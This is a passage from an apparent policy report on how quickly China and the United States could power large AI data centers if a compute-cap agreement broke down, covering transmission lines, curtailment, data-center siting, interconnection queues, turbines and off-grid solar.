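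This is roughly what State Grid intends. It expects the Shaanxi–Anhui line to deliver a little over 36 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 4.1 gigawatts, or half its capacity. The average is that low because most of the generating capacity supplying the line is wind and solar. Around noon on a windy day, those 11 gigawatts could produce more than the line can carry. On a still night they produce almost nothing, and the 4 gigawatts of coal plants can fill only half the line unless the rest of Shaanxi's grid supplies more.

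Those coal plants are there to steady the flow, but they also supply much of the electricity. Wind and solar have supplied only about a fifth of the electricity on UHV direct-current lines since 2021, according to Global Energy Monitor (2026), and coal supplies 42 percent. Xinhua's figure of nearly 60 percent "clean" power on these lines is compatible with this, because it also includes hydropower from the southwest. Global Energy Monitor counts 11 planned or unfinished lines from the desert wind and solar bases, and these lines come with another 40 gigawatts of coal. The government plans to trial lines that carry only renewable power.

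Meanwhile, the west is wasting more and more electricity. China curtailed, or left unused, 5.4 percent of its potential wind and solar output in 2025, up 1.7 percentage points from 2024, according to 刘's *2030年我国新能源消纳将达28亿千瓦以上* (2026). Solar curtailment exceeded 5 percent in all five northwestern provinces and 10 percent in Qinghai, Xinjiang and Gansu, according to 中财网's *西北新能源胜负在消纳 光伏利用率跌破90%倒逼系统升级* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, the national curtailment rates rose to 8.1 percent for wind and 8.8 percent for solar.

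The real losses may be much larger. CREA and GEM (2026) estimate that China curtailed 360 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 49 percent from a year earlier, including curtailment that official statistics leave out. That would be around a fifth of China's potential wind and solar output, more than twice the official rate. The curtailed power averages 83 gigawatts, though much of it comes in bursts when the sun is high or the wind is strong.

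Curtailment is partly due to a shortage of power lines and partly due to contracts. Long-term contracts reserve much of the demand for coal plants, so buyers can't just switch to solar power when the sun comes out. Gao Chi of the Regulatory Assistance Project, an energy policy group, told Carbon Brief that this inflexibility was a "major contributor" to curtailment, and that newly proposed contract rules might entrench it.

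Provincial habits also hinder electricity trade between provinces. Each province used to balance its own supply and demand, and the national market meant to replace that system is not due to be fully in place until 2035, according to Yicai. A province that imports more power runs its own plants less, and those plants employ local people and pay local taxes. It is hard to say how much trade this prevents. REN21's *China*, a case study by a renewable-energy policy network, mentions the influence of "local economic priorities" only in general terms.

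The government expects the waste to continue for some time. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 accepts a national utilisation rate of about 90 percent, and as little as 85 percent in some regions. Global Energy Monitor estimates that 315 gigawatts of capacity at the desert bases will need transmission to other regions by 2030, enough to fill 27 lines, while China plans to build about ten for them, according to Mining Weekly's *China's world-leading renewable megabases rely on coal-heavy transmission, report finds*. If that is right, the bases will have to sell the output of nearly 200 gigawatts of wind and solar nearby.

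### Where a sudden AI load could connect

A data center could be one of those customers. Next to the western plants, it would need only a substation and a short connection to the network that already collects power for export, not a new UHV line. Coal plants there could generate more at night, and wind and solar power that would otherwise be wasted could reduce coal use during the day. Shaanxi had 56 gigawatts of coal and other thermal plants in 2023, against a peak demand of 39 gigawatts, although some of those plants were already generating for other provinces. If that weren't enough, dispatchers could keep power in Shaanxi that would normally go to Anhui and have Anhui's own plants make up the difference.

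The government already favors this arrangement for ordinary computing. Its plan calls for using more western power in the west. By the end of September 2026, local authorities had approved 12 projects that connect computing sites directly to renewable power.

A data center in the east depends on existing transmission lines and its province's own power plants. A half-used 8-gigawatt line has about 4 gigawatts of spare capacity on average, close to the 3.9 gigawatts that one million H100e would draw from the grid. But much of that capacity is available at night, when solar farms are idle, so western coal plants would have to supply the power then. On a hot evening, the line may have no spare capacity.

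A government in a hurry could remove some of these limits by decree. It could suspend coal contracts, overrule a province that wanted to protect its own plants, or order factories to use less power so that a data center could keep running. But it could not make an 8-gigawatt line carry 12 gigawatts, or build another line in less than about two years.

A breakout measured in months would therefore depend mainly on sites beside the western plants. Eastern sites could contribute where existing lines and local substations had room. That might be enough for a few gigawatts spread over several provinces, but not for a single 10-gigawatt campus. New UHV lines would help only if China had started them well before it broke the agreement, which the MIRI draft would allow. A cap that lasted until 2030 would give China time to finish most or all of the 15 lines it has planned.

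## East Data West Computing and the siting of Chinese data centers

China already has many data centers near its western power plants, largely because of a national programme called East Data West Computing (东数西算). The programme moves data processing from the crowded east to regions with cheap land, cool air and surplus electricity. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces it to a March 2020 document from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central government's planning agency. The NDRC proposed launching it in May 2021, and the government ordered construction to begin on 17 February 2022.

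The network has eight hubs containing ten clusters of data centers. Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou have one cluster each, and Chengdu–Chongqing in the southwest has two. The other four are in the eastern hubs, so the programme's name is a little misleading: Zhangjiakou near Beijing, Wuhu and a second cluster in the Yangtze delta, and Shaoguan in Guangdong. TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, reported in September 2026 that the eight hubs held more than 80 percent of China's AI computing. But *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) puts western China's share at only 32.6 percent in June, and the east's at 55.9 percent.

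New sites in the hubs must limit wasted energy, measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its servers. The average Chinese data center had a PUE of 1.5 in 2021. The programme requires less than 1.25 in the east and less than 1.2 in the west, where cold air helps with cooling. At 1.2, the fleet of one million H100e described earlier would take 3.6 gigawatts from the grid instead of 3.9. The NDRC said in 2024 that new data centers in the hubs would get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources.

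Direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by June 2024, and officials said it had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan in total. In January 2025, officials projected 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) of investment in national data infrastructure over five years. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calls that figure "peanuts". *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies outspent their four largest Chinese rivals on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma suggests that part of the gap exists because Chinese companies rely heavily on state-backed data centers and so build fewer of their own.

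### What the official totals count

China aimed for 300 EFLOPS of national computing capacity by 2025 and had 268 by September 2024. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. These totals count 32-bit operations, while an H100e measures 8-bit speed. An H100 does about 30 times as many operations per second in 8-bit as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so dividing the national total by its 8-bit speed doesn't give a meaningful number of chips. The total also includes ordinary processors that nobody would use to train a frontier model.

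Some regions count in 16-bit instead, including Ningxia, which reported 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Its main cluster, Zhongwei, has a target of 800 EFLOPS by 2027, which Hanso thinks "seems unfeasible". National officials now publish a separate total for AI computing, which reached 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to the state newspaper China Youth Daily. The newspaper does not give the precision, so the total could equal about 2.6 million H100e if it is 16-bit or about 1.3 million if it is 8-bit. The total adds up theoretical peak speeds across hundreds of sites and many brands of chip.

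The computing capacity of single clusters is also uncertain. Ningxia Daily reported that Zhongwei had 186,000 AI cards with a combined 130 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. That could be equivalent to 131,000 H100s or 66,000, depending on the number format used to measure the EFLOPS.

### How a data center in Zhongwei gets its power

Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, has ten large data center parks. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance have data operations there. The city's computing load doubled in a year to 313.5 megawatts, according to China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026).

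A developer usually starts by signing an agreement with the city. In April 2026 the solar company Jinko Power agreed to build a one-gigawatt data center there on about 53 hectares, for 24.5 billion yuan. It plans to finish in 2028, according to KrASIA's *Chinese solar giant Jinko to supply power to desert AI data center*. Besides land, the city promised to help Jinko obtain quotas for solar farms and access to power, as Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reports.

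The grid company, a branch of State Grid, then has to connect the site. Five 750-kilovolt substations feed a double ring of 330-kilovolt lines around the cluster, and 110-kilovolt lines run from there to the data centers. Each data center gets a main supply and a full backup. State Grid says it builds this network ahead of demand, so that a customer can connect as soon as it signs. According to Science and Technology Daily, it joins the talks while the city is still trying to attract an investor, and the mayor leads a joint team that deals with other departments. The claim about building ahead of demand is slightly overstated, because a 330-kilovolt substation for new computing load was still under construction when Xinhua photographed it in late September 2026.

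Some of the electricity comes directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm that China Datang, a state-owned power company, built near the cluster and connected to it with four dedicated 110-kilovolt lines. The farm began supplying power in February 2026 and formally opened on 2 May, according to pv magazine's *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm* (2026). Datang was also building a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm about 40 kilometers to the south, which was due to be connected in September. The wind power travels through the public grid, and data centers buy it under contract.

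Datang expects the whole project to generate 4.3 terawatt-hours a year, including 0.97 from the solar farm. That is nearly twice the 2.29 terawatt-hours that the data centers it serves should need. But the data centers' demand is a steady load of about 260 megawatts, and on a still night they depend on the rest of Ningxia's grid for nearly all their power.

Other direct-supply projects have the same limitation. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, 360 megawatts of wind and solar with a dedicated line cover 43 percent of a data center's consumption, according to Xinhua, and the developer hopes to reach 86 percent by building more. Operators can also raise their reported share of green power by buying green certificates, even while their servers run on coal. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that a China Mobile data center in Zhongwei gets over 80 percent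 of its electricity from green power, but Science and Technology Daily's version of that figure includes certificates. In a breakout, data centers with dedicated solar lines would still need their grid connection.

### Prices and subsidies

Electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, so a small discount can decide where a company builds. Data centers in Ningxia pay about 0.042 yuan (0.6 US cents) less per kilowatt-hour than in 2022. Many sign multi-year contracts with wind and solar companies to fix their price. CGTN's *China launches first green power project integrating computing power, electricity supply* (2026) puts the savings at the Zhongwei park at $14.6 million a year, or about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour the solar farm produces.

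None of this would matter much to a government breaking a compute cap. A fleet of one million H100e running for 73 days at 3.6 gigawatts would use 6.3 terawatt-hours. Ningxia's price cut would save less than $40 million on that electricity, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips. Cheap power would affect a breakout mainly through the buildings and substations it had drawn to the west years earlier.

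Local governments also offer construction grants and vouchers that customers can spend on computing. Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found clients and installed the clients' equipment. Hanso presents this as a remedy for the empty buildings that other cities had been paying developers to put up.

### Planning computing and electricity together

In 2026 the government work report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, called for "coordination of computing and electricity" (算电协同) for the first time. Four ministries issued an action plan that spring encouraging data centers to sign long contracts for renewable power and move flexible work to hours when electricity is cheap. The energy plan for 2026 to 2030 came out in June. Ma points out that it treats computing as an electrical load that can absorb surplus wind and solar, whereas the previous plan discussed data centers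 as infrastructure to build. The largest data center clusters are in the regions that waste the most renewable power.

Wang Hongzhi, head of the National Energy Administration, said that computing tasks needing a quick and reliable response would get a guaranteed power supply, while those that can wait should adapt to the grid, according to China News Service. By the end of September, 24 provinces had issued rules for direct renewable supply. The 12 computing projects approved by then made up just over a tenth of all direct-supply approvals, so factories and other users are still the main customers.

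The coordination has worked in small trials. One evening in August, 11 data centers in northern Hebei cut their load by more than 100 megawatts within ten minutes of a request from State Grid. In September, data centers in Fuzhou and Xiamen on the southeast coast sent some of their work to Zhongwei. During a breakout, the government could use the same arrangements to reduce or relocate ordinary computing to make room for a training run, although 100 megawatts is a small fraction of the 3.6 gigawatts in the example above.

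### Half-empty halls

*全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that China has over 500 AI computing centers and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. Many have few customers. The article describes a new hall in western China, designed for 100,000 Chinese AI cards, where less than 20 percent of the racks held equipment. An industry association found rack utilisation of 34 to 41 percent in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. It also noted that many western sites mainly stored data, and some analysts call the East Data West Computing programme "Eastern Data Western Storage".

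Local officials want different things from data centers than companies do, because their superiors look at investment, rack numbers and theoretical computing speed. These all rise when a data center opens, even if it has no customers. Hanso cites reporting by *MIT Technology Review* that struggling property investors moved into data centers and that local officials exploited the system to get subsidies. In the first quarter of 2025, 128 AI computing projects had a combined budget of over 430 billion yuan, according to the blogger 科技四少.

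Utilisation can mean several things, so the most quoted figures need some care. 凤凰网 distinguishes five kinds, including the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of installed machines that are switched on, and how hard the chips work. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* mentions rates as low as 20 percent without specifying the kind. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, estimates that Chinese AI centers use less than 30 percent of their chips' capacity. He multiplies how heavily the chips are loaded, about 50 percent, by the share of rated performance they reach, about 60 percent. Even well-run training falls far short of peak speed, so his figures imply that about half the capacity is idle and that most headlines about 70 percent standing empty are wrong.

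Another common figure, that customers used 36.8 percent of the available AI computing in 2025, can't cover the whole country. It is based on 1.4 billion card-hours used out of 3.8 billion available, and 3.8 billion card-hours is only about 430,000 cards running all year, little more than twice what Zhongwei had.

Utilization also varies widely around the averages. 郭 reports that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full, while many with lesser brands stand idle because customers would have to adapt their software. Alibaba's chief executive says its cloud has almost no idle cards. A government looking for idle chips would therefore mostly find those hardest to train on. It could also commandeer better chips, but it would have to take them from paying customers.

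### Why training can be far away

Latency, the delay before a response arrives, increases with a data center's distance from its users. Light in a fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a message sent 1,500 kilometers and back takes at least 15 milliseconds. Indirect routes and switching equipment add more. Data from Qingyang, for example, goes west to Lanzhou before turning southeast. 郭 puts the delay between some regions and Shanghai at up to 100 milliseconds, while the most demanding customers want 5. A 100-millisecond delay rules out remote control of a self-driving car. It matters less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, but an application that makes dozens of requests in a row may become noticeably slow.

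No user is waiting for each step of a training run. Engineers copy the data to the site beforehand and collect the finished model at the end. A hypothetical 60 terabytes of text would take under six days to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line, or the developer could send it on disks. Such a line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which would be trivial for a frontier training run, though Hanso says it can be 75 percent of the total cost of some computing jobs.

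Chips training a model together must be close to each other because they constantly exchange results. For a model with a trillion internal numbers, one full set of updates at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes. Sending it over that same line would take more than four hours, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. Faster lines and less frequent exchanges would help, but a thousand spare racks in each of 50 cities would still be much less useful than 50,000 in one place. This seriously weakens any plan to use China's scattered empty halls.

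### How much of the empty space could hold AI servers

Chinese statistics measure data center capacity in "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each, whatever the size of the actual cabinets. China had 14.45 million of these in use in March 2026, enough for about 36 gigawatts of IT power. Its data centers consumed 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 19 gigawatts. If cooling and other losses added 40 percent to the servers' consumption, the servers themselves drew about 14 gigawatts. That is some 22 gigawatts below the racks' capacity, a difference seven times what one million H100e would need at 3 kilowatts each.

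This is a rough upper limit because the rack and electricity figures are from slightly different dates, operators need spare capacity for changes in load, and a data center's grid connection may be too small to power all its racks. In Zhongwei, the same calculation with a PUE of 1.2 gives about 310 megawatts of unused rack capacity in May 2026, enough for roughly 100,000 H100e. That capacity is filling up, as data centers across Ningxia used more than twice as much electricity in the first eight months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025, and their peak load reached 467 megawatts.

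Many of the halls are also unsuitable for AI servers. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip used earlier, a server with eight H100s draws about 12 kilowatts, nearly five times the allowance for a standard rack. Newer AI systems can draw over 100 kilowatts per cabinet and need liquid cooling because air can't remove that much heat. One Zhongwei data center that Ningxia Daily visited uses cold air rising through the floor, which works well for storage but not for these systems.

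Operators could use an older hall by spreading the servers out. A hall with 10,000 standard racks has 25 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 2,080 H100 servers, or 16,700 chips. If each standard rack is a physical cabinet, about four out of five would stay empty. Electricians would have to run thicker cables to the occupied cabinets, and technicians would have to redirect the air and install a fast network across a much larger floor. The substation and main cooling plant could stay unchanged. For the densest systems, the operator would also need to install pipes and pumps and perhaps strengthen the floor, which would take up much of the time saved by reusing the building.

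Recent AI halls are better candidates. Jinko's planned 1-gigawatt site would have about 50,000 racks, or 20 kilowatts per rack (Oladimeji, 2026, *Jinko Power Targets 1GW Solar-Backed AI Data Center Project in Western China*). *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) describes how the computer maker Sugon fit 100,000 AI cards in a hall of about 2,000 square meters in Zhengzhou by immersing them in cooling liquid. The western hall with less than 20 percent of its racks in use was designed for AI cards, so it could presumably take tens of thousands more with little alteration, and a dozen halls like it would be more useful in a breakout than several million ordinary racks.

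Empty data center halls in western China would speed up activation only for chips that don't already have a site with power. The NDRC has tightened the rules on where companies can build large data centers and wants weak sites to consolidate, so if a cap is signed in a few years, the west might have fewer empty halls, but more of them fit for AI.

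## What slows and speeds power for US data centers

American developers can usually buy chips but have to wait for electricity, which is the opposite of the problem facing the owners of China's half-empty data centers. Until recently, American utilities had little reason to build. Electricity demand grew by 0.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2019 and by 1.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). The recent growth is modest by Chinese standards, but it followed 15 years of almost none.

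### From request to connection

In much of the United States, regional grid operators run the network and treat new power plants and new large users in roughly the same way. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the steps. A developer files a request and joins the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for the operator's study and approval. Many operators now ask for a large deposit and proof that the developer has land to build on.

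The operator then does a system impact study, adding the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and looking for equipment that would overload. Suppose a 300-megawatt data center wants to join a line that has 250 megawatts to spare at the worst hour of the year. The operator would conclude that an upgrade is needed and estimate its cost, even if the line has enough room at almost every other hour.

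The developer can pay for the upgrade or withdraw. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer stays, the operator works out how to connect the site physically and sends a second bill. If the developer accepts that too, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts construction.

Withdrawals slow down the projects behind them in the queue. Once a grid operator has assigned an upgrade to one project, it assumes in later studies that the upgrade will exist. If the first project drops out, the operator may have to repeat those studies. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242-megawatt wind farm's bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Operators now study projects in groups so that one withdrawal matters less, but developers have withdrawn 72 percent of all requests filed since 2000.

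The median wait for a power plant from request to operation rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Most of that time is spent on paperwork. Developers who signed agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months before signing.

A data center only has to join the queue for new power plants if it brings a plant that will feed the grid. But slow queues also affect other data centers indirectly, because a grid that can't add plants quickly will eventually have no firm capacity left for new users.

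### The queue for large users

Texas has an especially long queue of large users waiting for power. ERCOT, the operator that supplies about 90 percent of the state's electricity, had requests for 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Data centers alone accounted for 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, according to Works in Progress. By mid-2026 the total had passed 438 gigawatts, more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts, and nearly 90 percent of it came from data centers (ERCOT 2026).

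The queue of large projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid is a poor measure of future demand. Developers file speculative requests before they have customers, and some file the same project in several places to see which utility answers first. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker built from slides by ERCOT, the grid operator, shows 9.0 gigawatts with approval to switch on in March 2026 and only 3.9 gigawatts in operation. Serious projects still have to wait while ERCOT sorts through the speculative requests.

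ERCOT responded by studying projects in batches instead of one at a time, starting with "Batch Zero" in July 2026. According to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*, applicants need technical studies and financial commitments to get in, and they must show that their sites can stay connected through a voltage dip instead of dropping off the grid all at once. In early August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a verification process before any data center could advance, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026).

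Requiring financial commitments also thins out the queue. Utilities increasingly want letters of credit, deposits or "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for power whether it uses it or not. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* complains that many utilities pay no penalty if they deliver power late.

### PJM runs short

The shortage of firm capacity is clearest in PJM, the largest American grid, which serves 67 million people from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. PJM holds auctions in which power plants promise firm capacity for a future year at a price in dollars per megawatt per day.

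| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Shortfall against PJM's reliability standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | none |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (the cap) | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (the cap) | about 6,500 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325 (the cap) | 6,831 MW |

The first two prices come from PJM's *Tighter Supply/Demand Balance Drives Higher Pricing Across the Region*, the third from the American Public Power Association, and the last two from the July 2026 results (PJM, 2026). The whole region first fell short in 2027/28. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7 percent in 2028/29, so it is forecasting "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk" rather than blackouts.

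The auction also shows that a high price does little to add supply quickly. PJM secured 138,318 megawatts at eleven times the 2024/25 price, but only 525 megawatts came from new plants and improvements to old ones. A company that wants to build a plant because of the July price still has to get through the queue and find a turbine.

### Federal rules for large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) spent much of 2026 trying to speed up connections. On 18 June, it ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM but not ERCOT, to defend their rules for large users within 60 days or propose better ones. It asked for faster studies, clearer costs, arrangements for data centers beside power plants, and new services for users who can reduce their load. FERC (2026) suggested counting any new commercial or industrial site with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more as a large load.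 The orders did not change any rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*).

One operator, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), had already acted. Its grid covers much of the Great Plains, and it aims to give large users a decision within 90 days. In June FERC also let SPP offer interruptible service for up to seven years while a utility finishes the upgrades, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). A data center could start up years before its full connection is ready if it accepts power cuts.

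PJM has had a harder time. It wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be a big improvement on the 34 months it took to reach an agreement in 2023, but the year covers only the study, and construction comes afterwards.

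### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Even with an approved connection, a developer needs equipment that factories can't make fast enough. Every large site needs transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty circuit). Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, report that grid transformers, high-voltage breakers and the special steel in transformer cores often have backlogs of several years. They cite waits of four to seven years for gas turbines, depending on the model, though the fastest delivery any manufacturer reported to them was about three years.

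GE Vernova expects to build 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028, and Siemens plans to go from 17 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 30 by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). Those two companies and Mitsubishi Heavy have about 85 percent of the market. They are American, German and Japanese, so a confrontation with China would not cut off the main source of turbines, although it could interrupt the supply of some parts and materials.

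Solar panels and batteries are much more exposed to a Chinese export ban than transformers and switchgear are. China makes most of the world's panels and nearly all of the cathode material for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, the usual kind for storing grid power. Newkirk and colleagues warn that a trade or geopolitical disruption to the supply of either would delay the solar projects they study. American buyers can also get transformers and switchgear from South Korea, Mexico and Europe, so a ban would probably lengthen an already long wait for that equipment without stopping deliveries.

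An embargo would not affect equipment already in service. It would hurt the United States most if the country had planned to build its extra power after the cap broke down, and least if it had stockpiled transformers and batteries during the pause.

### Gas on site

Data centers most often get around the queue by generating their own power on site. The plants can be permanent or run only until a grid connection is ready. xAI used them this way in Memphis, installing 422 megawatts of gas turbines when the grid could supply only 8 megawatts. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering some form of off-grid supply, for speed or reliability.

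Developers in a hurry often choose aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted jet engines. Epoch AI found a few that cost over 50 percent more than larger combined-cycle plants, which reuse their exhaust heat to make more electricity. But smaller turbines can take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for a combined-cycle plant. Other developers use reciprocating engines, which work like large car engines. Each produces only a few megawatts, so a big site needs dozens, but they are made in different factories, so they avoid the turbine backlog.

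On-site gas power is expensive by the power industry's standards, but it costs little compared with what an AI data center can earn. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gas plant for a one-gigawatt data center with no grid connection costs about $5 billion, and that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year from the same gigawatt. That revenue figure is at the high end, but even at a quarter of it, the plant would cost less than three months' sales. SemiAnalysis also reports that several developers are planning sites of more than 5 gigawatts in Texas, where permits for on-site gas are easier to get.

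### Solar and batteries without a grid

Solar power with batteries avoids both the grid queue and the turbine backlog. Newkirk and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether it could supply an AI data center on its own. They modelled a site with 100,000 H100s and a maximum load of about 131 megawatts at 4,317 places across the continental United States. At each one they compared four supplies:

- solar and batteries using ordinary alternating current
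- solar and batteries using direct current throughout, which avoids some conversion losses
- on-site gas turbines with diesel backup
- a grid connection

For every hour of a typical weather year, they calculated how much power the chips and cooling would need and how much each system could deliver. Each off-grid system had to cover the full load in at least 99 percent of hours. They then searched for the cheapest design that met this standard and added the cost of waiting.

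**speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction + operation + value of idle chips) / electricity delivered**

They discounted all of these over 27 years at 7 percent a year. They counted an idle H100 as a loss of $2.40 an hour, the going rental price. They assumed that solar and batteries would take 24 months to build, gas about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the state.

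The grid was generally the cheapest option when the value of idle chips was left out. When it was included, direct-current solar was cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If gas took three years instead of four, solar was cheapest in about 55 percent of locations, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent.

By rough arithmetic, leaving chips idle for a year while waiting for power costs as much as paying extra for off-grid solar for eleven years. At $2.40 an hour each, 100,000 H100s are worth $2.1 billion a year. Off-grid direct-current solar in West Texas costs about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the model, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. At an average load of about 100 megawatts, the difference is roughly $190 million a year.

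Sunlight over the worst five days of the year predicts a solar site's cost far better than its annual total does, because the batteries have to last through the longest cloudy spell. For two sites with almost the same yearly sunlight, the cost came out at 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in foggy northern California.

Newkirk and colleagues' weakest assumption is how long a data center waits for a grid connection. They had no good data on waits for large users, so they used the wait for power plants in each region. If a data center could get a connection in two years, solar would no longer be faster, and the grid would usually be the better choice because its power is cheaper. They also assumed that a developer can find the land without delay, and they left out the cost of grid upgrades, an omission that favors the grid. Some of the direct-current safety equipment isn't on the market yet.

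For a breakout, the best result in the study is still 24 months. A government could shorten that by skipping permits, or by accepting power in 90 percent of hours instead of 99, which would require fewer panels and batteries. At 90 percent, a 73-day training run would take about 81 days. But the United States would need to already have the panels and batteries in the country, given where most of them come from.

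### Connections that accept cuts

Data centers can get power faster by using plants and lines that already exist. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand each year, so much of their equipment is idle most of the time. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A new data center that agrees to cut back during the hours of highest demand can use that capacity the rest of the year.

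Researchers at Duke University, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that if new data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, American grids could serve about 76 gigawatts of them without new power plants. A cut of 1 percent would raise that to 126 gigawatts.

Cutting a data center's annual electricity use by a quarter of one percent is equivalent to losing 22 hours at full power. The Duke researchers spread the cuts over about 85 hours, so a data center would lose about a quarter of its power on average during those hours and could keep most of its chips running. If all 85 hours fell within a single training run, the run would finish less than a day late. Training is also easier to pause because the software already has to save its progress regularly in case chips fail.

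At the 1.5 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, plus 30 percent for cooling and other losses, 76 gigawatts would run 39 million H100s. So the US surplus in ordinary hours, though smaller than China's, is also far more than a breakout would need. However, the estimate covers generation across whole grids, and a site can't use spare power if its substation is full. Epoch AI adds that nobody has tried flexible demand at anything like 100 gigawatts, so unexpected problems are possible.

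A few arrangements of this kind already exist. Google has agreed to reduce its load on request in Indiana and Tennessee, and SPP has its interruptible service. PJM will offer three new services for data centers beside power plants. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes one that lets a data center take interruptible power until its upgrades are finished, another that reserves a fixed amount of grid power, and a third that supplies power only when it is available. FERC settled some of the terms in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

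Companies prefer flexibility to be voluntary. When PJM proposed making cuts in power use compulsory if too few users volunteered, data centers objected that existing customers had no such duty, and utilities argued that PJM lacked the authority.

### Epoch AI's case against the power bottleneck

In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued that most people overrate America's power problem. It says American electricity output stayed flat because Americans didn't want more electricity, though commentators often present the flat output as proof that the country can't build. If demand had grown while supply stayed fixed, prices should have soared, but after inflation they barely changed in twenty years.

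Epoch AI then assumes that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looks for sources of that power. GE Vernova and Siemens alone should make more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by then. Solar could add 200 gigawatts of nameplate capacity over five years, which Epoch AI reduces to 40 gigawatts to allow for nights and clouds. Flexible demand could free up another 76 to 126 gigawatts.

AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power they use, so a developer who can afford the chips can afford to pay triple for electricity. By paying more, a company can move up the queue for turbines or use an inefficient plant that can be built quickly. Epoch AI concludes that power will delay construction by months, not years.

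CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* had taken the opposite view that March, calling electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and thought meeting that need would be a significant challenge. Six months after Epoch AI, Works in Progress agreed that the country has enough electricity but still considered connecting it the main bottleneck. Epoch AI borrows its phrase about pulling gigawatts "out of thin air" from Dean Ball, but Ball's *Out of Thin Air*, on Hyperdimensional, says that shortages of transformers, lines and turbines are unlikely to end fully within a few years.

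The turbine figures are the weakest part of Epoch AI's total because they cover the whole world, and the United States provides only 20 to 40 percent of each manufacturer's revenue. At that share, the United States would get 40 to 80 of the 200 gigawatts, and ordinary utilities would want much of that capacity. AI companies could outbid those utilities, but diverting a turbine from a utility in PJM would leave PJM with even less firm capacity. FERC's October ruling also suggests that flexible demand faces more legal trouble than Epoch AI expected.

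The argument about price has held up better. Its strongest support comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, not including China. The model covered construction, chips, taxes, electricity and revenue over a twelve-year life. The paper then varied one input at a time for the American site.

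| Change | Loss over the site's life |
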